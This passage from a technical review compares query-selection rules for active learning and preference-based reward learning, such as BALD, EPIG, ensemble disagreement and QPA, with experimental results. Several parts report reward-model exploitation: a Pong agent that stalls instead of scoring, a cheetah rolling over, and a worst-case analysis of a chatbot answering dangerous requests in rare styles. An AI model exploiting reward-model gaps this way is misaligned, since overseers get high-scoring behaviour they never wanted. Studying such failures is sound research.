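Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the rules on two-dimensional points drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces extreme values. Larger pools contain more extreme points, and BALD tended to select them. Its accuracy therefore fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution. With 100,000 points to choose from, BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG still worked well.

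The researchers then used images of handwritten digits. In the messiest version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained equal numbers of all ten digits, and the other eight were labelled "neither". EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in this version and in two tidier ones, and its advantage over BALD was largest in the messiest. It did nearly as well when the researchers replaced samples from the true target with random images from the pool. This approximation may have worked because an average over the whole pool gives little weight to outliers.

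Collective outliers only partly fit this diagnosis. Questions about text in images are relevant to visual question answering, since they form a sizeable share of the benchmark and users would like answers to them, but the models could not learn to answer them. EPIG calculates the value of a label from the model's own predictions, so it could also favour such questions if those predictions wrongly implied that one answer about text would help with others.

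EPIG also relies on the model to judge which inputs are alike. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth, 2025) showed that this can fail when the encoder, the part of the model that summarises each image, was trained without labels on a messy pool. In chest X-rays, for example, bones, implants and scanner artefacts vary more than the sign of disease does. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth addressed this by retraining or fine-tuning the encoder at intervals on the labels collected so far.

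On a task of detecting fluid around the lungs, with 6,000 labels, EPIG reached 77.8% accuracy with the fixed encoder, and random choice reached 74.7%. With the fine-tuned encoder, EPIG reached 83.2% and random choice reached 81.7%. Fine-tuning the encoder therefore helped more than switching from random choice to EPIG, and random choice with the fine-tuned encoder beat EPIG with the fixed one.

Avoiding irrelevant examples isn't enough either. In a test that mixed two target digits with pictures of clothing, the SIMILAR rule used 486 of its 500 labels on the digits, and its model reached 93.8%. EPIG with the fine-tuned encoder used 206 labels on them and reached 99.6%. The two methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the selection rule, but a label that marks an image as irrelevant can evidently be useful.

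### Reward differences that change behaviour

In reward learning, the predictions are themselves only a means to choosing a good policy. Lindner and colleagues, whose food-collecting robot needed to ask about only two of four foods, turned this into a general rule called Information Directed Reward Learning. It works as follows:

1. Draw several plausible reward functions from the learner's current beliefs, and train a policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
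2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

The third step leaves out anything that would change the rewards of both policies equally. Targeting the difference in reward also avoids a long series of questions about which of two nearly equal policies is better.

In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of movement. After 20 questions, the swimming robot's *regret*, its shortfall from the best policy, was 2.4 under this rule, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The rule first chose clips near the starting position and moved on as the robot learned to advance, while the other methods spread their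 questions over the whole corridor. The rule led to a much better policy, but the learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

The gains were less consistent on eight standard control tasks with neural networks, where the rule learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few. The rule was also slow to run, taking about 40 hours for the corridor runs compared with two or three for the other methods, because the learner had to keep retraining its candidate policies.

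*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for agents that learn from demonstrations. A rule that targets the reward may seek precise values for states the agent already knows to avoid, while one that targets the policy skips them. The paper still recommends targeting the reward when researchers want to know the reward itself, as in studies of animal behaviour.

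Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that measures how well two reward functions agree, and the learner picks the question

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\sim P(w\mid Q,q)}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

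where $q$ is the answer, and $w$ and $w'$ are two sets of weights drawn from the beliefs that remain after it. Nobody knows the true reward, so each plausible reward takes a turn at standing in for it. If $f$ measures whether two rewards rank trajectories in the same order, questions lose their value once all the plausible rewards agree on the order, even if the weights are still uncertain. Ordinary information gain about the weights is a special case. It gives equal importance to a weight that affects nearly every trajectory and one that affects very few.

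Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$, based on predicted answers, on rankings, and on a measure that ignores reward changes that don't affect the best policy. Simulated users answered questions in one setting, and the learner had to apply the learned reward in another. In one experiment, the questions were about where one model of robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the reward was for a different arm. In another, the questions were about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, and the reward was for comments about philosophy. The new method beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic one. Bıyık, a co-author, had earlier proposed information gain for these problems. The "true" preferences about comments were random weights on features such as readability and sentiment, so the Reddit result doesn't show that the method captures what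 actual readers like.

In the most direct recent comparison, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) simulated a clinician who compares pairs of outcomes for Parkinson's patients, each described by 13 symptoms and side effects. The learner estimates how often one treatment's outcome would be preferable to another's. BALD targets the clinician's preferences in general, and EPIG targets the answer for each relevant pair of outcomes. The paper's new rule targets only the overall proportion, which determines the choice of treatment. The table gives the mean squared error in that proportion after 80 comparisons, in thousandths.

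| Selection rule | Nearly identical treatments | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| BALD | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| EPIG | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Treatment-targeted rule | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The narrower target helped a lot when the treatments differed, especially when few questions could be asked, but made little difference when the treatments were nearly identical. When the treatments differed strongly, the error after 150 comparisons was 0.6 under EPIG and 0.4 under the new rule, but still 3.4 under BALD.

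### Choosing the target

*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives BALD and EPIG from the same general formula by changing the quantity the learner is trying to find out. A designer who wants more than general knowledge of the parameters has to specify that quantity, and may not have the data to do it. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest using unlabelled samples from the setting where the model will run, or reweighting the pool if the designer knows how common each class will be there. If neither is possible, the pool itself can serve as the target. For a robot trained in simulation, Ellis and colleagues say the target set should consist of real robot trajectories, which may be hard to get before the robot is deployed.

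A narrow target can also leave the learner with a poor model of its own uncertainty. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not reward learning a model's hyperparameters, the settings that determine things like how quickly a function can change from place to place. If those settings are wrong, the scores based on them will be wrong too.

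The more serious danger is a target that leaves something out. If the designer of the two-region model left region B out of the target, B's EPIG score would be exactly zero however uncertain the model was, and the learner would never ask about B. A test set drawn from the same target would not reveal the gap. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a reward learned for good behaviour in one environment may generalise poorly to others. Giordani and colleagues warn that their method may learn less accurate preferences for groups of patients who are rare in the target population.

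A designer can give extra weight to cases where mistakes are more harmful, so the target doesn't have to match how often each case occurs. In the two-region example, EPIG would select B first if errors there were given at least 28 times as much weight as errors in A. That weight might be reasonable if B contained the crashes, but the designer would have to know about B to assign it.

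## Disagreement against random choice in Atari games and simulated robots

A designer can avoid many of these problems by picking queries at random. Random choice needs no uncertainty estimates, and it doesn't favour questions that people can't answer or that have little to do with the task. But it may waste questions on answers the reward model can already predict. Since 2017, researchers have compared random choice with ensemble disagreement and related rules in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, with mixed results.

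### Three predictors and ten times as many candidates

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, each on its own random sample of the comparisons collected so far. The agent's reward was the average of their normalised predictions. To choose questions, the system drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needed and had each predictor forecast which clip a person would prefer. It then showed people the pairs whose forecasts varied most across the three predictors.

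Three predictors give a coarse measure of disagreement. If each one votes for one clip in a pair, and a fraction $p$ of them vote for the first, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$. Three predictors can then produce only two scores, 0 if they agree and 2/9 if they split two to one, so all disputed pairs tie for the highest score. Predicted probabilities give a finer ranking than votes, but the variance of three numbers is still a noisy estimate.

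With 700 comparisons from people, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, it learned a good deal in most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. These results are for the system as a whole, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

### What happened without the selection rule

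To find out, Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, repeating the experiment with one component of the system removed at a time. One version kept the three predictors but picked pairs at random. Another used a single predictor, so it had no disagreement to measure and also picked at random. The robot experiments used 700 labels and five runs of each version, and the Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and three runs. A program supplied the labels and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the results can't be due to human mistakes.

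The paper reports that selection by disagreement "actually impairs performance" in some tasks. It presents the ablations as learning curves, without a table of final scores, and the text doesn't name the tasks that suffered or say by how much. Small differences between the curves would mean little, because each curve averages only a few runs and training was less stable on a learned reward than on the true one. The ablations support the claim that disagreement had no reliable advantage over random choice more strongly than the claim that random choice was better.

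### Questions from the start of training

A separate ablation gathered all the queries at the beginning of training, when the agent had learned very little. This version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the questions stopped. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won. Once the agent learns to return the ball, it spends its time in situations that nobody has labelled.

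Poor selection isn't needed to explain this failure. The queries were representative of the agent's behaviour when people answered them, and they became unrepresentative as the policy's visitation distribution moved. A better acquisition function couldn't have fixed the problem if the early clips contained almost no scoring. (Disagreement can add to the problem by favouring clips of behaviour that the policy has already abandoned, which is another possible explanation for its mixed results.)

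The full system kept asking questions throughout training. In the Atari experiments, it first collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour and then asked for more at a gradually falling rate, which had halved after about five million frames. It also trained the reward predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that answers about new behaviour would have enough influence.

### Seven explanations for the mixed results

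Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, set out to explain why disagreement had not reliably beaten random choice. By then, as Clarke notes, the 2018 successor to the Atari system had dropped active selection. The thesis considered seven possible causes:

1. The system kept adjusting the same reward model and never retrained it from scratch, which may give early answers too much weight.
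2. It chose too many questions at once. Each question in a batch may be informative, but several of them may ask nearly the same thing.
3. Variance was the wrong acquisition function.
4. An ensemble was the wrong way to estimate uncertainty.
5. The uncertainty estimates were poor in general.
6. The reward was so easy to learn that random questions were enough.
7. The agent produced too few informative clips for the rule to find.

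Clarke tested most of these on CartPole, a standard task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A program compared the clips, and an ensemble of five networks estimated the uncertainty. Clarke tried four acquisition functions: entropy, BALD, the standard deviation of the predictions, and the variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the more likely answer. None did significantly better than random choice. Even in this simple task, the results varied so much that Clarke had to average 40 runs.

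Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch of answers helped both BALD and random choice. Choosing one question at a time, instead of several as in the first attempts, reduced the number of labels BALD needed, which suggests that large batches had contained redundant questions. But with both changes, all four acquisition functions still did about as well as random choice. Replacing the ensemble with dropout, which compares predictions from one network with different parts switched off, made no significant difference either.

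To test the uncertainty estimates, Clarke drew 50 candidate pairs in each round and added 50 copies of one of them. Half of all random questions would then be copies, while a rule with good estimates should ask about the copied pair only once. The copies did not significantly harm BALD, but random choice performed poorly. This is a fairly easy test, because recognising an already labelled pair takes less skill than ranking unfamiliar ones. However, the average estimated information gain rose from 0.06 to 0.16, when it should have fallen because half the pool was redundant copies.

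The most likely explanation for the CartPole results is that the task was too easy. The agent needed only about 30 labels to solve it. In earlier work on image classification that Clarke cites, BALD did no better than random choice until it had about 50 labels, probably because uncertainty estimates are poor when a model has seen so little data. The agent had therefore learned CartPole before the estimates were good enough to help.

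### Rare events in a gridworld

Clarke then moved to a grid of 16 cells in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal. A harder version adds a lava cell near the goal, and the agent loses 1 point for entering it. The table gives the share of clips in Clarke's simulations in which an agent that moves at random reaches the goal or the lava. The last two rows follow from those shares if each pair contains two independently drawn clips.

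| | Without lava | With lava |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that reach the goal | 17% | 1% |
| Clips that enter the lava | – | 4% |
| Random pairs that include a goal clip | 31% | 2% |
| Random pairs whose clips earn different rewards | 28% | 10% |

Without lava, BALD again failed to beat random choice. With lava, BALD and the standard deviation both needed fewer labels than random choice. Random choice would take about 50 attempts on average to include a goal clip from an untrained agent, but a learner with an acquisition function can search many more candidates than it asks about. If the learner asks five questions in a round, five random pairs have about a 10% chance of including a goal clip, while a pool of 50 candidate pairs has a 63% chance.

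However, the search can fail when useful clips are rare. If only one clip in 10,000 reached the goal, 50 candidate pairs would have a 1% chance of including one, and even a perfect acquisition function would usually have nothing useful to pick. Searching a larger pool takes much more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clips, so 1,000 clips form almost 500,000 pairs. Clarke's example of this problem is Enduro, an Atari driving game in which an agent that explores at random hardly ever passes another car. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labellers partly solved the problem because they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

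The variation ratio did significantly worse than the standard deviation in the lava gridworld, which Clarke found surprising. A likely reason is that 90% of random pairs there are exact ties. With two possible answers, the variation ratio ranks pairs in the same order as entropy, so it also favours predicted ties. The standard deviation ignores these ties if all the networks agree on them.

Clarke concluded that two properties decide whether active selection helps. The reward model must need enough comparisons for the uncertainty estimates to become useful, and the agent must produce informative behaviour often enough for some of it to reach the candidate pool. The gridworld evidence for this is thin, with one run of the version without lava and three of the version with it. Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step for the lava version, so the rarity of rewards was not the only difference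 between the two. Later experiments provide more evidence about uncertainty estimates, easy tasks and the supply of informative candidates.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown compared two ways of estimating uncertainty while keeping the acquisition function the same. Their learner asked about recorded behaviour and measured disagreement either among seven separately trained networks or among 30 predictions from one network with dropout. They then trained a policy on the learned reward. With the seven networks, choosing questions by disagreement led to a higher-scoring policy than choosing them at random on 14 of 16 datasets, although on five of those the margin was less than 4 points on a scale where the true reward scores 100. With dropout, disagreement beat random choice on only four datasets.

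This suggests that poor uncertainty estimates can cancel the benefit of selection, but policy scores also depend on things other than the questions. When Shin and colleagues trained the policy with a different algorithm, disagreement among the networks went from beating random choice in two maze tasks to doing worse in both. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is a more direct measure of what it learned. On that measure, disagreement among the networks beat random choice in all six tasks they reported. In one of these, which involved merging traffic, the reward model predicted 88% of new comparisons correctly after disagreement-based questions and 84% after random ones, but the policy scored 89 after disagreement-based questions and 110 after random ones.

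Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, replaced the ensemble with a single probability distribution over reward models. The obstacle is size. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 adjustable numbers, and recording how each of them varies with every other takes almost 29 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, avoids this as follows:

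1. Train the network briefly on a few labelled comparisons and record how its parameters move.
2. Find the 200 main directions of that movement, and from then on let the parameters vary only along them. The table of 29 million entries shrinks to 40,000.
3. After each answer, update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements.
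4. Draw 100 reward models from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each candidate pair.

On 12 datasets of simulated robots and mazes, with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF predicted new preferences at least as well as four other methods, including ensembles and dropout. It was also about five times as fast as an ensemble. With randomly chosen questions, it still matched or beat the other methods, so part of the improvement came from learning more from each answer.

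Unlike in CartPole, the acquisition function mattered. All five methods did at least as well with information gain as with random questions, while disagreement and entropy each made at least one method do worse. The conditions favoured information gain, though, because the simulated person chose between clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. When Zhou and Bıyık used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the labels well. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to differences among the workers' preferences, which their method doesn't represent.

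### Tasks that barely need a reward

CartPole was easy because answers to a few randomly chosen questions were enough. Shin and colleagues found benchmark tasks in which the agent needed no answers. They replaced every reward in standard recorded reinforcement learning datasets with zero or with the dataset's average. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a policy trained with the average reward scored 1,193, while one trained with the true rewards scored 1,152.

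This happens because the training algorithms stay close to the recorded actions. If the recordings show competent behaviour, the agent can do well by imitating them, whatever rewards the reward model predicts. Performance got clearly worse with uninformative rewards on only five of the 17 tasks. Choosing questions by disagreement among the seven networks beat choosing them at random on four of those five, all except the traffic task.

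Zhou and Bıyık used datasets from the same collection. Their methods differed in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies they trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well. Perhaps the differences between the reward models were too small to matter, but good performance on some of the datasets may also have barely depended on the reward. On such datasets, two selection rules can tie even if one selects much better questions.

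### Giving the rule something to choose from

When informative behaviour is rare, it can help to have the agent explore before anyone answers a question. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested an algorithm that does this, PEBBLE, in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. PEBBLE first rewards the agent for visiting as many different states as possible, so that even the first questions cover a variety of behaviour.

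Lee and colleagues compared selection rules for PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per rule. Ensemble disagreement and entropy both beat uniform random choice. A rule that spread the questions as widely as possible over the candidates did not beat random choice, and it was slower to run. Every rule started with the same initial exploration, so these results suggest that estimating uncertainty can help once the candidates are varied enough. But the comparison covers only one robot, and Lee and colleagues found that the effects of design choices differed from task to task.

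The benchmark also tested simulated people with particular flaws. One made mistakes 10% of the time, one paid most attention to the end of a clip, and one answered "equal" when the difference in reward was small. The third gave more "equal" answers under the uncertainty-based rules than under the others, but robots trained under those rules still performed better. Near-ties may have been useful because this simulated person recognised them perfectly, which real people can't do.

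In a small test by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 random pairs of clips from a maze task. Retraining the networks between questions would have been too slow, so the learner chose 15 answers to use after all of them had been collected. It did this separately for each person and again with all 600 answers pooled. A policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6.

| Selection rule | Six separate pools of 100 (average) | One pool of 600 |
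|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 119.8 | 122.5 |
| Disagreement, seven networks | 117.3 | 122.6 |
| Information gain, seven networks | 116.8 | 103.6 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 105.8 | 106.2 |
| Information gain, dropout | 109.6 | 106.9 |

Random choice was slightly better than disagreement among the networks for four of the six people, and the two were almost exactly equal on the pooled answers. Shin and colleagues argue that the selection method matters more when there is more to choose from. In simulation, where the learner could search the whole dataset for this maze, disagreement scored 86 and random choice scored 72, on the scale where the true reward scores 100. The small pools probably limited disagreement, but pool size can't be the whole explanation, because information gain scored much lower on the larger pool. With six people and one maze, some of these differences may be due to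 chance.

### How much each question shows

Some of the effort spent choosing clips might be better spent on setting their length. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot for two simulated people with conflicting preferences. Picking the highest-entropy pairs from ten times as many candidates consistently beat uniform random choice over five runs, but only by a small margin. Clip length had a larger effect. With 300 questions per person, single-step clips led to faster learning at first, but progress soon levelled off and 50-step clips overtook them. They kept random selection as their default because it was simpler and achieved most of the available performance.

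Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand what was happening in even a short clip, and beyond a certain length the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which answer time grew in this way. LEMUR's simulated people answered instantly, so its experiments counted questions and ignored the time that real people would spend watching.

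## Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Choosing questions by disagreement and choosing them at random may also perform alike because both methods draw on the same outdated behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that people keep answering questions about things the agent used to do, so the answers improve the reward model for situations the agent no longer encounters. They call this *query-policy misalignment*.

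### How old behaviour gets into the questions

Many agents learn *off-policy*, which means they keep training on experience from earlier versions of their policy. They store this experience in a *replay buffer* so that they can learn from each step many times. PEBBLE, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot, works this way and also takes its candidate questions from stored trajectories. Agents that train only on fresh experience avoid the misalignment, but they need far more time in the simulator.

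Suppose the store holds 100 trajectories, and the agent has changed so much that only the latest 10 resemble what it does now. If the learner draws the two clips of a pair independently, 81% of pairs contain no current behaviour and only 1% compare two current clips. Ranking the pairs by disagreement doesn't correct this, because the score doesn't include a clip's age. The Pong agent that got all its answers at the start had a similar problem, but here the questions can be out of date even while people are still answering them.

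### Eight questions about the way to a corner

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a point that has to move from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps along the diagonal. The paper's main text describes the space as a 10-by-10 square, but its appendix gives coordinates from −10 to 10, which would make the area four times as large.

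A program compared clips of five steps, using the distance to the goal as the true reward. The learner could ask only eight questions, one at a time, so it could gain at most 8 bits. It always picked the first pair at random from the stored trajectories. After that it followed one of three rules:

- Uniform selection kept picking stored clips at random.
- Disagreement selection picked the stored clips with the most ensemble disagreement.
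- Policy-aligned selection picked clips that the agent had recently produced.

The researchers plotted the third, fourth and fifth pairs each rule selected over the area the agent was visiting at the time. The clips from uniform and disagreement selection typically lay outside that area, while the policy-aligned clips lay inside it. The learning curves show policy-aligned selection well ahead, though the paper gives no final scores for this task.

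The reward model that learned from recent clips differed from the true reward. It penalised detours more strictly than a reward based on distance to the goal would, which gave the agent clearer guidance. As in Lindner and colleagues' experiments, a better policy did not require a more accurate reward model overall.

Hu and colleagues then calculated, in three simulated robot tasks, how likely the current policy was to produce the clips that people would see. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's clips. Restricting PEBBLE to recent clips raised it and considerably improved performance. This is their cleanest evidence, because only the source of the questions changed.

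### Asking only about the latest trajectories

Their full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), takes about 20 lines of extra code in an existing PEBBLE implementation. It works as follows:

1. Keep a small separate buffer of the agent's most recent trajectories, usually 10, and discard the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
2. Pick pairs of clips from this buffer at random and ask a person to compare them.
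3. Cut 20 pairs of shorter clips from each answered pair, give them the same answer, and retrain a single reward model on them.
4. Use the new reward model to recalculate the rewards of all stored experience.
5. Train the agent on batches that come half from the recent buffer and half from the whole replay buffer.

The last step is there because the agent uses the reward model only indirectly, to learn a *Q-function*. This function estimates the total future reward that follows each action, and it also has to be accurate in the situations the current policy reaches. The older half of each batch lets the agent keep learning from past experience. In EPIG's terms, QPA treats the current policy's behaviour as the target distribution.

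The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which extends PEBBLE by having the reward model label some of the clips itself. A program supplied the answers. The first four rows give average total reward and the last three give success rates in percent. Each figure is an average over five runs, with its standard deviation.

| Task | Questions | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
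| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
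| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report. The evidence is much stronger for locomotion than for manipulation, where leads of five to seven points over PEBBLE are small compared with the variation between runs.

These scores also reflect the extra short clips and the mixed batches, so they don't isolate the effect of the questions. When the researchers added the components to PEBBLE one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped, but the full improvement required both recent behaviour and mixed batches. The listed settings give PEBBLE's query buffer a size of 100. If that is right, PEBBLE wasn't searching the agent's whole history, and making the window ten times shorter was enough to improve the results.

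In a small test with people, two labellers gave 100 answers about the running cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The labellers could skip pairs they found hard to judge. Their answers led to more natural running than the program's did. The program compared only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah that slid along lying down above one that stood still, and the agent sometimes learned to roll over.

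### Mixing in older questions

A learner that asks only about recent behaviour might miss good behaviour from long ago. To test this, Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire replay buffer and the rest from the buffer of recent behaviour. Performance on the locomotion tasks declined, although the paper shows this only as curves. They argue that random picks from the entire buffer include high-reward behaviour only by luck and use up answers that would have guided the current policy.

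The result is good evidence against asking about random old clips. It is weaker evidence about exploration in general, since the replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done. Questions about what the agent might do next could still be worth asking.

The window can also be too short. QPA did not always do better with five trajectories to choose from than with ten, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the two clips in a pair were then more likely to resemble each other. That would be the same problem as with the near-identical driving clips.

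### What the error bound proves

Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in the agent's estimates of future reward. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one and $d^\pi$ the visitation distribution of the current policy $\pi$. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over $d^\pi$, and that the agent's estimate $\hat Q$ of future learned reward is wrong by at most $\alpha$. Then

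$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|Q^\pi_r-\hat Q\right|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Here $Q^\pi_r$ is the true future reward under the current policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 they used, an average error of 0.01 per step could add up to an error of 1 in the estimate.

So if the reward is accurate where the agent goes, the agent can judge its present behaviour fairly well. But to improve, it has to judge actions it rarely takes, and the bound doesn't cover those. The bound also doesn't show that questions about recent behaviour will make $\epsilon$ small. Its proof assumes that one more step leaves the visitation distribution unchanged. That holds for an agent that has settled into a routine, but not for one that starts every episode at the same point, and for such an agent the bound can fail.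 Hu and colleagues offer the bound only as an intuitive explanation.

### A small average error and a bad policy

In a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) describe what can happen when a policy moves away from the data its reward model was trained on. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A training distribution counts as *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on it leads to a policy whose regret is below some limit $L$. They express the error as a fraction of the range of the true reward.

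The good news is that any distribution that includes every possible state and action is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $R$ is the true reward, $J_R$ is a policy's expected total reward and $D(s,a)$ is the share of the training data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The smallest share is the problem. Take a small world with 10,000 equally common state–action pairs and a regret limit of 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, the average error would have to be below about seven millionths of the reward range. A cleverer proof couldn't relax this much, because Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

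For a fixed $\epsilon$, a failure is easy to construct. Suppose a bad policy uses only states and actions that make up less than 1% of the training data. A reward model could give them the maximum reward and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error would be below 1%, yet the bad policy would score at least as well as any other. If there are 100 bad policies with no states and actions in common, then in any dataset at least one of them accounts for 1% of the examples or less, so every training distribution is unsafe at that error level.

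Fluri and colleagues think language models may meet these conditions. A chatbot could answer a dangerous request in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost no examples of most of these styles. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't remove the risk if the reference model gives bad answers a low enough probability.

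This is a worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if no real training run would produce that model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often such models occur in practice.

The analysis also assumes a training distribution fixed in advance, while QPA keeps adding to it. If the reward model overrates some behaviour and the policy moves towards it, the next batch of recent clips will include that behaviour, and a person can rate it lower. The result therefore applies most directly after the questions have ended. In the quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once it received no more answers.

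### Good behaviour that the agent never tries

Asking about recent behaviour does not correct the reward model when it underrates a good route. The policy avoids that route, so recent clips never show it and overseers cannot say that it is good.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) give an example from a navigation task in *PB²*. The first four answers led the reward model to favour the upper left of the map, and QPA was still stuck there after 20 answers. Their own method, which trains three agents at once, found the way to the high-reward area. One agent maximises the learned reward, as in QPA. The other two also earn a bonus for going to places that distinguish them from the other agents, so they spread out. They get this bonus only while their predicted reward is at least 90% of the first agent's. People then compare clips from different agents.

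The table gives average total reward in their 2D navigation task over five runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Questions | PEBBLE | QPA | PB² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −324 | −406 | −211 |
| 6 | −156 | −285 | −141 |
| 8 | −196 | −235 | −179 |
| 10 | −165 | −112 | −127 |

PEBBLE, which takes its questions from older trajectories, did better on average than QPA with four, six or eight questions. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in a similar task with eight questions. QPA's scores had standard deviations of about 160 at those three budgets, so the ranking is uncertain. But it is plausible that drawing questions from the current policy's behaviour is riskier when only a handful of answers have determined where the policy goes. With ten questions, QPA was ahead of both.

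Clips from a single policy also tend to look alike. QPA and PB² performed about equally on robot tasks with perfect answers. Driss and colleagues then had the program answer at random whenever the total rewards of two clips were within 10% of each other. With this change, PB² scored about 750 on the walking task, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

They also tried replacing the bonus with an ensemble, so that each agent followed a different reward model. The models became so similar that the agents behaved much like QPA's single agent. If ensemble members often become this similar, disagreement between them will be a poor guide to what the reward model hasn't learned.

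### Combining recency with uncertainty and variety

QPA doesn't account for uncertainty, so it may select questions whose answers the reward model can already predict. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined on-policy selection with uncertainty in *DUO* ("diverse, uncertain, on-policy"), which selects questions in three stages.

The first stage favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce, whatever their age. It adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in each stored trajectory:

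$$O(\tau)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The method picks a trajectory with probability proportional to how many standard deviations its score lies above the average, and never picks one at or below the average. It can therefore pick an old trajectory if the agent would still act that way, whereas QPA would have discarded it. The method then cuts the chosen trajectories into clips and pairs the clips at random.

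The second stage uses three reward models. It drops every pair for which all three favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. This filter would rule out pair A in the invented example with three predictors, much as Zhao and Jun recommend.

The third stage removes near-duplicates. It describes each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step, sorts the pairs into clusters and selects the pair nearest the centre of each cluster for a question. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically, so a round may have fewer questions than the designer allowed. Comparing pairs by reward avoids repeated questions about different ways to fall over, which may all be equally bad.

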